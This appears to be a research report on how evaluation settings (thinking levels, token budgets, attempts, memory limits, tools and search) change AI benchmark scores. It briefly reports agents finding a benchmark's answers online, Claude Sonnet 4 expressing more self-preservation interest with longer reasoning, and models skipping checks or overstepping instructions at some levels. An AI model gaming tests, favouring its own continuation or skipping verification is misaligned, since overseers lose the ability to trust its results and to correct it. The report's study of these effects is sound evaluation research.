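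Opus 5.5 rejects requests that turn thinking off or set a fixed thinking budget, so a script that does either will fail visibly. An evaluator who has been tracking Claude Opus models without thinking can't continue the series past Opus 5. The closest available substitute is the low thinking level, at which the model still reasons about hard problems.

Setting both models to high corrects for the change in default level, but not for the change in how much thinking "high" produces. Such changes are common. Anthropic says that the levels on Sonnet 5.5 don't produce the same amount of thinking as on Sonnet 5, and that Sonnet 5 at medium is comparable to the older Sonnet 4.6 at high. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said the model thinks more at higher levels than Opus 4.6, particularly on later turns of an agent's work. It also changed how the model divides text into tokens,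 so the same input could take up to 35% more tokens, and token counts from the two models are not exactly comparable.

The default can also depend on the product. With Opus 4.7, Anthropic raised the default in Claude Code, its coding product, to xhigh, while the API default for the same model was high. A developer who tried the model in Claude Code and an evaluator who called it through the API could both say they had used the default, even though they had used different thinking levels.

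The names have even less in common between companies. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) accessed several companies' models through LiteLLM, a library that translates one set of settings into each company's own. LiteLLM turned "high" into a budget of 4,096 thinking tokens for Claude models. OpenAI doesn't disclose what its levels mean in tokens. A table that lists Claude and OpenAI models at "high" therefore doesn't compare them at equal amounts of reasoning.

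The same library, LiteLLM, used to decide whether a model accepted a thinking level by checking whether its name looked like that of an OpenAI "o-series" model, such as o3. GPT-5 accepted levels, but its name didn't match the pattern, so no one could set its level through LiteLLM until the library changed.

Some evaluators deal with this by treating each level as a separate entry. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, includes the level in the model's name, as in "GPT-5.5 (medium)". The company also specifies levels for the models it uses as judges. In one test, it uses Claude Opus 4.8 at max, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at high, to grade work against checklists. It uses newer models, one of them at medium, to compare two pieces of work in the same test.

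### What a higher level costs and gains

Reports on the effect of a thinking level are most useful when they give the cost or token count next to each score. *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs* (Dubach, 2026) does this for the top settings of GPT-5.6 Sol, using the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' weighted average over several benchmarks.

| Level of GPT-5.6 Sol | Index score compared with High | Cost per task compared with High |
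|---|---|---|
| High | – | 1 |
| Xhigh | +2 points | About 1.5 times |
| Max | +4 points | More than 2 times |

The first two points raise the cost to 47% above that of High, and the next two bring it to at least double. At Max, the model also takes about 146 seconds to start writing its reply. Dubach chose High for interactive work, but an evaluator measuring the most the model can do would choose Max and publish a different score for the same model.

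Anthropic describes a similar curve for Claude Fable 5.2, without figures. The high setting already provides most of the gain. Above that, gains are uneven across tasks, and moving from xhigh to max often brings only a small improvement. For Opus 5, Anthropic says in its migration guide that max can help on the most demanding tasks but tends to cause overthinking on simpler ones. These are a developer's descriptions of its own products, though a developer has little commercial reason to discourage customers from using its most expensive setting.

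How early the curve flattens depends on the questions as well as the model. Extra reasoning can't raise the score on questions the model already gets right, or on those far beyond its ability. Suppose 20% of a benchmark's questions lie in between, and a higher thinking level raises the model's success rate on them from 30% to 70%. The total score then rises by 8 points. If 60% of the questions lie in between, the same improvement adds 24 points. As models get better, more of an old benchmark's questions become easy for them, and the measured effect of thinking level shrinks.

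Saxton (2026), in *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, gave a mid-priced model two tasks. One was a piece of code with eight planted faults, checked by 13 hidden tests, and the other was a set of ten mathematics and counting problems. He ran each task three times at each thinking level (low, medium and high). All 18 runs got full marks, and because the model already did so at the low level, the tasks couldn't measure what a higher level adds. The high level took about 50% longer than low on the code and a third longer on the problems. Saxton notes that these results don't show how thinking level affects long, hard work.

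### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and colleagues built their leaderboard to compare models, benchmarks and harnesses in one system. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 task attempts that cost about $40,000. The models were leading or inexpensive ones from 2025, including GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.1. The benchmarks covered programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The researchers could afford only one run for most combinations.

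Runs that cost more were not reliably more accurate. On eight of the nine benchmarks, the most expensive run was not among those with the best accuracy for their cost. On six of the nine, models that used more tokens tended to score higher.

The choice of harness often had a large effect on scores. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 real software bugs, o3 fixed 46% of the bugs in SWE-Agent, a harness built for such work, and none in a general-purpose harness. GPT-5 fixed 46% and 12%, respectively. The specialized harness did better for 11 of the 12 model configurations on that benchmark and for 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where the model must reproduce the results of published research from its code. On Online Mind2Web, which tests the use of live websites, GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini did better with the SeeAct harness, and the Claude models did better with Browser-Use.

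The researchers also used a language model to search the run records for problems. On three benchmarks, an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file appeared in roughly 40% of failed tasks. In eight cases, an agent found the benchmark's answers online. One official harness for a customer service test included test questions among its worked examples. The team discarded the results of its runs with that harness, which had cost about $1,000.

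Kapoor and colleagues studied the thinking level in 36 comparisons, each between two settings of the same model in the same harness on the same benchmark. The settings were low and high for o4-mini. For three Claude models, they were no thinking and LiteLLM's "high", which sets a thinking budget of 4,096 tokens. The paper's abstract reports "higher reasoning effort reducing accuracy in the majority of runs".

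The results don't quite show that. According to the body of the paper, the higher setting produced equal or lower accuracy in 21 of the 36 comparisons. The accuracies in its appendix confirm that count, but they show 17 decreases, 4 ties and 15 increases, so more thinking went with lower accuracy in slightly less than half of the comparisons.

A higher thinking setting raised accuracy in 15 of the 36 comparisons, lowered it in 17 and left it unchanged in 4. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 15 would occur about 86% of the time, according to a sign test that excludes ties. Counting the ties as failures makes the split 21 to 15 and lowers that probability to about 40%. The average change over all 36 comparisons was a gain of 0.4 points. These results don't show that more thinking generally lowered accuracy or reliably raised it.

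A sign test ignores the size of each change, and some of the changes were large. The biggest loss was on a set of 50 airline customer service tasks, where Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 54% without thinking to 32% with it. That is about three standard errors by Wang's rule of thumb for two runs on the same questions. Even if thinking had no effect anywhere, there would be about a 6% chance of at least one gap that large among 36 comparisons, so this result is suggestive at best. The biggest gain is much harder to explain by chance. On 307 problems from the US computing olympiad (USACO), o4-mini rose from 31% at the low thinking level to 58% at high, a gap of about seven standard errors even when the two runs are treated as independent.

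The o4-mini and Claude parts of the experiment also tested different things. The 12 comparisons with o4-mini include 6 gains and 4 losses, with an average gain of 4.1 points. The 24 with Claude models include 9 gains and 13 losses, with an average loss of 1.4 points. In half of the Claude comparisons, the run with thinking cost less than the run without it, so "high" often didn't mean more work overall. The model may have needed fewer turns or given up sooner. Results with 4,096 thinking tokens are also weak evidence about today's higher levels, since Anthropic suggests starting with a limit of 64,000 output tokens for Opus 5 at xhigh or max.

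For o4-mini, the appendix also shows how much more the model wrote at the high level. These are six of the twelve comparisons.

| Benchmark | Low: accuracy and cost | High: accuracy and cost | Output tokens, high compared with low |
|---|---|---|---|
| USACO (programming contests) | 31%, $21 | 58%, $44 | 3.5 times |
| CORE-Bench Hard, general-purpose harness | 16%, $23 | 36%, $45 | 7.5 times |
| GAIA (research questions with web access) | 48%, $81 | 56%, $185 | 8 times |
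| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 27%, $4 | 27%, $11 | 3.7 times |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini, SWE-Agent | 54%, $259 | 50%, $248 | 0.9 times |
| AssistantBench (errands on the web) | 28%, $9 | 24%, $16 | 6.4 times |

In the SWE-bench row, the model wrote less at the high thinking level than at the low one, so that comparison hardly tests the effect of more reasoning. The 4-point drop is only two bugs out of 50. On ScienceAgentBench, the model did reason more at the high level, which nearly tripled the cost but left accuracy unchanged. AssistantBench had only 33 tasks, so its drop could easily be chance.

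The same change of thinking level can also have opposite effects in different harnesses. On CORE-Bench Hard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy was 11 points lower with thinking in the specialized harness and 7 points higher with thinking in the general-purpose one. With 45 tasks and one run each, either change could be noise. But an evaluator who used only one harness would have got a one-sided impression, as would one who tested only one thinking level in Gerstmayr and colleagues' temperature experiment.

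### When more thinking hurts

A model that keeps reasoning after it has found the right answer has more chances to switch to a wrong one. Hallie writes that Anthropic watches for overthinking during training because it makes the model less effective. Saxton cites a September 2026 post in which Anthropic's Lance Martin writes that at too high a thinking level, the model keeps deliberating after the evidence has run out, which can make the answer worse. At too low a level, it stops before it has enough evidence.

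Saxton also cites a test by the company FutureSearch, which ran more than 150 web research tasks on four leading models in early 2026. For three of the four, higher thinking levels gave equal or worse scores at a significantly higher cost. FutureSearch says this is because the hard part of these tasks is finding the information, which longer deliberation doesn't help with. This would fit o4-mini's results on AssistantBench, but not its gain on GAIA, which also requires web searches. Because "equal or worse" again includes ties, the finding is stronger evidence that the extra spending was wasted than that the extra thinking lowered scores.

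Controlled experiments give stronger evidence that longer reasoning can itself lower accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks designed so that accuracy falls as models reason for longer, such as simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details. Claude models became more distracted by those details the longer they reasoned. OpenAI's o-series models resisted the distractions but relied too much on familiar problem framings. Because the researchers designed the tasks to bring out such failures, the results don't show how often longer reasoning lowers accuracy on ordinary benchmarks.

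The same study included questions about AI risk and found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in self-preservation when it reasoned for longer. This result is based on one 2025 model's written answers, which may differ from what the model would do as an agent.

Anthropic's documentation describes other changes in behavior that matter for safety tests. At lower levels, Opus 4.7 does only what the user asked for. Haiku 5.5, when it works as an agent with long instructions, is more likely to skip a check or stop early at the low level. A model tested at a low level could therefore do better on a test of whether it oversteps its instructions and worse on a test of whether it verifies its work before acting. Anthropic gives no rates for either behavior, so to make a safety claim about a deployed model, an evaluator would have to run the test at the levels its users will get, including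 the product's default.

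## Limits on tokens, time, attempts and machine resources

Every test limits how much a model can write in one reply, how many tokens it can use on a whole task, how many attempts it gets, and how much time, memory and processing power it has. When a run hits one of these limits, the scorer normally records a failure, even if the model was close to succeeding. Models that reason at length need higher limits to finish. Raising the limit on a single reply increased one model's score from almost zero to 93% on the same questions. The other limits tend to have smaller effects, which vary a lot between benchmarks.

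### Output limits

The output limit is the maximum number of tokens a model can write in one reply. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) changed only this limit while testing the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school math problems.

| Output limit (tokens) | Replies that hit the limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.1% |
| 64 | 100% | 2.3% |
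| 256 | 59% | 51.6% |
| 512 | 3% | 92.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.2% |

The model explains its working before it gives the answer, so a reply cut off after 64 tokens rarely contains the answer. Nearly every reply finishes within 512 tokens, and doubling that limit raises the score by only about a point.

The token limit a model needs depends on the rest of the setup. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the same model as Verma on the same problems, with a limit of 256 tokens. The model scored 87.5%, compared with 51.6% in Verma's test. Only 11% of the replies hit the limit, probably because the prompt produced shorter replies.

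When a model is in thinking mode, its reasoning and answer usually count toward the same token limit, so the reasoning can use all the tokens before the answer starts. When Verma turned thinking on with a limit of 256 tokens, every reply reached the limit during the reasoning, and accuracy was 8.4%. Nie and colleagues found that with a limit of 512 tokens, the model scored 56.9% with thinking and 93.1% without, and that thinking caught up only when the limit was 2,048 tokens.

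The reasoning itself was fine. Nie and colleagues show this by splitting the score into two parts:

accuracy = F × (accuracy of finished replies) + (1 − F) × (accuracy of unfinished replies)

where F is the share of replies that finish. At 512 tokens, 37.4% of replies finished, and 99.0% of those were right. The unfinished replies were right 31.8% of the time, because the scorer accepted a number from the incomplete reasoning when it found no final answer. The total is 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8%, or 56.9%. A larger and newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored only 18.4% with thinking at the same limit, since it reasoned for longer and fewer than 1% of its replies finished.

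A model doesn't automatically shorten its reasoning to fit a token limit. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a limit of 2,048 tokens cut a small Qwen model's average accuracy from 62.4% to 31.9%. Versions of the model trained to produce roughly that many tokens scored 61.0% and 62.3%.

Current models can run out of tokens at much higher limits. *Recursive Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with a limit of 16,000 tokens, gave no answer to 51% of the questions it tried from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a broad set of expert-level questions. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) ran Gemini 3.8 Flash at the medium thinking level because at the high level it sometimes spent up to 61,000 tokens reasoning in a single call and hit its limit of 64,000 before completing the answer. On the coding problems in *GVS5H* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B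 scored 3.2 points higher when its limit was raised from 128,000 to 250,000 tokens, while GPT-5.6 Luna never reached 128,000 in 500 attempts.

Some failures come from limits that benchmark designers chose for older models. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks. One of them, SecEval, allowed 5 tokens for a multiple-choice answer. GPT-5.4's API rejected every request with a limit that low, and the model scored 0.3%. It scored 81.4% when the limit was 16 tokens. Another benchmark cut off each reply at the first line break, which Qwen3.6 wrote while still reasoning. Letting the model finish, and removing the reasoning before looking for the answer, raised its score by 85.9 points.

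Output limits can also change which model scores highest. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four open-weight models at seven token limits. On GSM8K, LLaMA-3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 62% to 49% at 256 tokens, but GPT-OSS 20B scored highest of the four at 1,024 and 4,096. On GPQA Diamond, even a limit of 4,096 tokens cut off Qwen-3 32B's output on 60% of the questions, compared with 0.5% for LLaMA-3.3 70B.

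A very high token limit can waste running time when a model gets stuck. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), only 31 of 45,000 replies reached the limit of 65,536 tokens, and 25 of those were repeating exactly the same text in a loop. One model spent more than half of its running time on its last 11 requests.

The share of missing answers is a quick check on how much a limit matters. If 13% of replies have no answer and the scorer counts them as wrong, completing them under a higher limit can raise the score by at most 13 percentage points, and may raise it by far less. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), doubling the limit cut DeepSeek R1's missing answers on legal questions from 13.1% to 1.9%, but the study's estimates stayed within their error bars.

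### Scoring only the finished answers

Leaving missing answers out of the score can inflate it, because models tend to finish the easier questions first. For example, ARC Prize Foundation's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports tests of OpenAI's o3 on two sets of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2. At the high thinking level, most requests timed out or returned nothing.

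| Puzzle set | Answers returned at high | Correct among those returned | Score if missing answers count as wrong | Score at medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 37 of 100 | 82% | About 30% | 53% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 15 of 120 | 6% | About 1% | 2.9% |

Counting only the finished puzzles would make the high level look far better than medium on both sets, but counting the unfinished ones as wrong makes it look worse. On ARC-AGI-1, o3's accuracy at the high level could have been anywhere from about 30%, if it had failed every unfinished puzzle, to 93%, if it had solved them all.

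The foundation found that answers returned sooner were more often right, and that the missing puzzles tended to be ones models also failed at lower settings, so the 82% is almost certainly too high. The foundation kept these results off its leaderboard. The 6% on ARC-AGI-2 comes from a single solved puzzle.

Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, treat replies cut off by a token limit as censored, the statistical term for cases where a study ends before the event being studied occurs. They asked Qwen3-8B several times for the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. One reply reached the right answer after 1,478 tokens, one reached a wrong answer after 3,032, and one was still checking small primes when it hit the limit of 4,096. No one knows how the third would have ended. Accuracy among finished replies can therefore change with the limit simply because different replies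 finish. Reporting the shares of right, wrong and unfinished replies avoids this problem.

Model rankings can change when the comparison includes only questions that every model finished. In Guedes de Souza and Panisson's test on 500 competition mathematics problems, GPT-OSS 20B had the highest overall score at a limit of 4,096 tokens, with about 71%, but Qwen-3 32B led with 86.7% on the problems that all four models finished. The overall score also depends on whether a model can finish within the limit.

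Missing answers are still common in 2026. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), the researchers had to rerun requests to get 23% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's replies to diagram questions at the high thinking level. Leaving those replies out would have raised the estimated benefit of extra tokens by about 9%. Researchers handle missing answers differently. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) counts replies that run out of tokens as failures, while *Seeking in Space* (2026) excludes a model from a ranking if more than 15% of its replies are affected.

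### Token budgets for agents

An agent's harness resends the history with every call, and evaluators often count these repeated tokens towards the token budget. The total therefore grows much faster than the transcript. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the transcript is 200,000 tokens long after 100 turns, but the model has processed about 10 million tokens.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of larger budgets. The study, done for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. The harness used compaction to keep long runs within the context window.

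| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

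The two coding benchmarks already had large budgets, which helps explain why their scores rose only slightly. HealthBench scores barely rose with a budget more than 600 times as large. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it covers only twelve problems and varies widely between models.

Some of these gains came from repeated guessing. Models could submit up to 999 answers in one run, and a run got credit for its best one. On HLE, the larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 8.3 points without it. A user who needs one final answer wouldn't get all of that improvement.

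AI agents can benefit from very large token budgets on cybersecurity tasks. AISI runs "cyber ranges", simulated networks that an agent has to break into step by step. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the 59% is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points, though the wording suggests it is relative. On a range with 32 steps, for example, going from 10 completed steps to 16 is a relative gain of 60% but a gain of only about 19 percentage points.

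A score that is still rising at the budget limit is a lower bound on what the model can do, because some of the runs that the harness stopped would have got further with more tokens. A better harness might also raise the score. Completed steps on a cyber range stay completed, so a larger budget can't reduce the score. The case for a lower bound is weaker when only the final answer counts, because a model can replace a good answer with a worse one. McFadyen and colleagues saw this happen on HealthBench.

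Each extra token helps less as the budget grows. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. At that rate of about 5 points per doubling, the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens. Even so, about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

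The token budget also affects how fast AI appears to be improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people. According to The Decoder, this length doubled every 67 to 91 days with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, but every 40 to 50 days with 50 million. A smaller budget is still useful for tracking progress. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that without the token limit, models would succeed too often for AISI to estimate these lengths reliably.

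### Attempts and cost per solved task

A model can easily fail a single attempt at a task it is able to complete. AISI reported in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview completed a cyber range called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, an evaluator who made only three attempts would have had a 34% chance of seeing no successes.

Extra attempts usually come with extra tokens, so a fair comparison keeps the total fixed. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts that each got a tenth of the tokens, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On HLE, splitting the tokens raised the average success rate from 42% to 61%. On SWE-Bench Pro, it raised the rate only from 67% to 70%. With less than about 23 million tokens in total, one long attempt did better on SWE-Bench Pro. An agent that gets 1 million tokens per attempt can't finish a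 software task that needs 3 million, however many times it tries. For some of the newest models, splitting the tokens lowered the score on FrontierMath even at the full budget.

Success rates alone don't show what a solution costs. The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI on its budget tests, proposed cost per success: the total cost of all attempts, including the failures, divided by the number of successes. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 100 times on a hard task at each of three token limits, with these made-up results:

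| Token limit | Average cost per attempt | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $1 | $100 | 2 | $50 |
| 10 million | $4 | $400 | 20 | $20 |
| 50 million | $12 | $1,200 | 30 | $40 |

At the lowest limit, most of the money goes to runs that stop too early, and at the highest, much of it goes to runs that have already gone wrong. The highest limit still gives the highest success rate, but its 10 extra successes cost $800, or $80 each. AISI and Irregular also found in their real results that the cost per success falls and then rises as the limit increases. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average.

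An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do would use the 50-million-token limit, but the $20 figure may matter more for judging how practical an attack is. OpenAI points out that a low success rate can still be a serious risk if repeated attempts are cheap, and an attacker can usually tell when a break-in has worked.

### Time, memory and processor share

When a test has a time limit, a model's score depends partly on how fast the provider's servers are. In an hour, a model that produces 50 tokens per second can write 180,000 tokens, while the same model running at 25 tokens per second on a busier server can write only 90,000. Tool calls also use up time, and they take longer when they get a smaller share of the test machine's processor.

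Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under the standard time limits, according to the summary page *Terminal-Bench 2.0*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports 92.1% with four-hour limits, about four times the usual length. That run also used corrected versions of some tasks, so the 10-point difference can't be attributed to the longer limits alone.

Memory limits can end a run abruptly. In tests of coding agents, each task usually runs in a container, an isolated environment on a shared machine. Each container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a maximum, and the system kills it if it exceeds the maximum. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company had set both to the amount recommended for each Terminal-Bench task, so a brief peak in memory use was enough to kill a container and end the run.

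Anthropic tested six resource configurations, from this strict setting to no limit at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strict setting, a statistically significant difference. The share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

Having fewer killed containers explains only part of the improvement. When Anthropic raised the maximum to three times the recommended amount, errors fell to 2.1%, but the success rate didn't change significantly because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Between that setting and no limit, errors fell by only 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4 points, because the additional resources let the model use approaches that had been impossible before. On one statistics task, for example, some models start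 by installing many data science packages. With tight limits, the container runs out of memory before these models have written any of their solution, while a model that writes the mathematics from scratch can still succeed.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with 10 attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction in several of its own models but hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models. It recommends setting the guaranteed amount and the maximum separately, far enough apart to absorb brief peaks in use but not so far that the test becomes easier. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a maximum of three times the recommended amount met both conditions.

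## Web search and other tools

Tools let a model look things up and run programs during a test, rather than rely only on its training. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), leading models of 2026 score about 5 to 8 points higher with tools than without. In one company's tests on visual puzzles, running code added 10 to 20 points. Search can also lower a score if the pages it returns don't contain the answer, or inflate it if they contain the benchmark.

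### How a model searches the web

Search grounding means letting the model retrieve web pages and base its answer on them. The harness first gives the model instructions for calling a search tool. The model then either answers the question directly or writes a query, which the harness sends to a search engine. The harness adds the results to the context, usually as a list of web addresses with short snippets. If the model requests a page, the harness fetches the text and may keep only the parts that look relevant. The model then answers or searches again. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested an agent that took 6 to 16 turns per question on average, depending on the benchmark.

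An evaluator can make the search tool optional or force the model to use it. When search is optional, a model may answer from memory, so two models with "search on" can differ greatly in how often they search. Forcing a search on every question removes that difference, but it also makes models search on questions they would have got right without it.

The search engine also affects an agent's score. Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this with BrowseComp-Plus, which is based on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that take persistent browsing to answer. BrowseComp-Plus replaces the live web with a fixed collection of documents, so an evaluator can change the retrieval system alone. Better retrieval raised accuracy and reduced the number of searches the agents needed. GPT-5, o3 and gpt-oss all ran at the high thinking level in these tests.

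Web pages appear, change and disappear, and the companies that sell search APIs don't disclose how they rank results. An evaluator who repeats a test six months later with the same model and search engine is giving the model different evidence.

Some search APIs accept filters. For example, Perplexity, a company that sells search-based agents, lets an evaluator block particular sites, allow only particular sites, or exclude pages published after a certain date. The date filter relies on each page's metadata, so it can miss pages without a date. The harness also limits how much the model can read. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of search agents, each search returned up to ten results, and the model had 250 steps and 256,000 tokens of context per question. The researchers note that leaving out compaction may have lowered the scores.

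### How a model runs code

Code execution follows the same cycle. The model writes a program, and the harness runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that can't affect other systems. The harness returns what the program printed, or the error message if it crashed. The model can then correct the program, write another one or answer.

Running code lets the model do arithmetic exactly instead of token by token. It also lets the model test an idea before answering. If a puzzle comes with worked examples, the model can run its program on them, and a program that fails is certainly wrong.

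The evaluator decides which software libraries to install in the sandbox, how long a program may run, which files it can read, whether its variables are kept for the next call, and whether the sandbox can access the internet. With internet access, the model can fetch web pages with a few lines of code, so a list of blocked sites has to apply to the sandbox as well as the search tool.

### Scores with and without tools

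Release documents often report HLE scores "with tools", which can mean search, code or both. The summary page *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Anthropic's scores for Claude Mythos Preview as 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. On 2,500 questions, a gap of about 8 points is far too large to be chance.

But search was only one of the changes between those two runs. The model also got code execution and programmatic tool calling, in which it writes code that calls the other tools. The harness also applied compaction every 50,000 tokens, up to a total of 3 million. McFadyen and colleagues found that a bigger token budget alone can raise HLE scores, so the 8-point difference reflects the combined effect of all these changes. The description of the setup doesn't give a thinking level for either run.

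Claude Fable 5's scores with and without tools come from different tables. Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's figure of 59.0% without tools, and OpenAI's September 2026 release post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 63.8% with tools. OpenAI's table gives the best score at any thinking level. If the 59.0% comes from a single level, some of the 4.8-point gap may be due to the thinking level rather than the tools.

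In the same table, GPT-6 Astra scores 57.2% on HLE with tools, behind Claude Opus 5 at 63.6% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0%. The table has no column for HLE without tools, so a reader can't tell whether weaker knowledge or weaker search explains Astra's lower score. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy said Astra's system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

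Independent testers decide for themselves whether to allow tools. Artificial Analysis runs HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, without tools, so its scores aren't comparable with the "with tools" figures in release posts. Six of the nine tests in its Intelligence Index allow tools, and the other three carry 30% of the weight.

The effect of code tools is clearest when the harness stays the same. On GDP.pdf, a set of 100 tasks based on long PDF documents, Fable 5 scored 29.8% without tools, 72.7% in an internal harness, and 87.6% in that harness with Python tools, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The first 43 points of improvement came with the change of harness. Python added the other 15, assuming the thinking level was the same in the last two runs. Artificial Analysis runs this test without tools, so its ranking doesn't reflect either improvement.

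ARC-AGI-2 tests reasoning with puzzles in which the model sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The software company Symbolica built an agent that lets the model write and run Python while it works on a puzzle. *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) reports that the agent raised the score of GPT-5.2, at the xhigh thinking level, by about 10 points over reasoning in text alone, and the score of Claude Opus 4.5 by about 20 points.

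Symbolica was testing its own product. Its agent also lets a model hand parts of a problem to further model calls, so code execution may not explain the full gain. Newer models have less to gain. GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, according to OpenAI's release post, so tools could add at most 5 percentage points.

### What the model knows and what it can find

Without search, a factual benchmark measures what the model knows and can work out. With search, the score also depends on what it can find. A simple formula separates the two:

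score with search = K × (1 − m) + (1 − K) × f

Here K is the share of questions the model gets right without searching, m is the share of those that it gets wrong once it searches, and f is the share of the remaining questions that it gets right by searching.

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly without search. With search, it gets 10% of those questions wrong but answers 50% of the remaining questions correctly. Its score with search is 36% + 30%, or 66%, a gain of 26 points. A second model has the same two rates with search but scores 70% without it. Its score with search is 63% + 15%, or 78%, a gain of only 8 points. The second model scores higher but gains less, even though both models search equally well.

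This may be why tools now add less to HLE scores. In 2025, web access raised Grok 4's score from 25.4% to 38.6%, according to figures that Wang and colleagues cite. Mythos Preview and Fable 5 started with much higher scores and gained less. The comparison is rough because the models and tools differ.

The *LiveBrowseComp* researchers measured K on benchmarks meant to require search. They removed all tools from six models and measured pass@4.

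| BrowseComp, best of four attempts | Without tools | Gain from tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.4% | 49.4 points | 69.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 28.5 points | 73.0% |

With tools, MiniMax M2.5 scores slightly higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro on this search benchmark because it could answer more questions before searching. If search never misled either model (m = 0), DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 62% of the answers it didn't already have, and MiniMax M2.5 found 51%. The tools included a code sandbox, so f doesn't measure search alone.

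To reduce the role of memory, the researchers created LiveBrowseComp, a benchmark of 335 new questions that each depend on at least one obscure fact published in the previous 90 days. All 11 models they tested scored below 2% without tools and between 28.0% and 43.2% with them. The same models had scored 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. The new questions don't seem inherently harder, since people using web search solved about 30% of each set.

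The paper's abstract gives the drop from BrowseComp to LiveBrowseComp as 25 to 40 points, but its results show drops of 14 to 36 points. DeepSeek v3.2 had the smallest drop, moving from last of the 11 models on BrowseComp to sixth on LiveBrowseComp. GLM 5.1 fell from fourth to seventh.

The researchers conclude that rankings on older search benchmarks don't reliably predict rankings on questions about new information. The rank correlation between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. With only 11 models, this difference could be due to chance. The near-zero scores without tools are much stronger evidence that the new questions test something different. That advantage will fade as later models train on pages from those 90 days.

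### When search makes answers worse

Under the formula, search can lower a score if it misleads the model more often than it helps. *LiveBrowseComp* created an extreme case by removing from BrowseComp-Plus every document that supported a correct answer. It kept the rest, including "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't lead to the answer. The search tool still worked normally.

| Model | Without tools | Search with the supporting documents removed |
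|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
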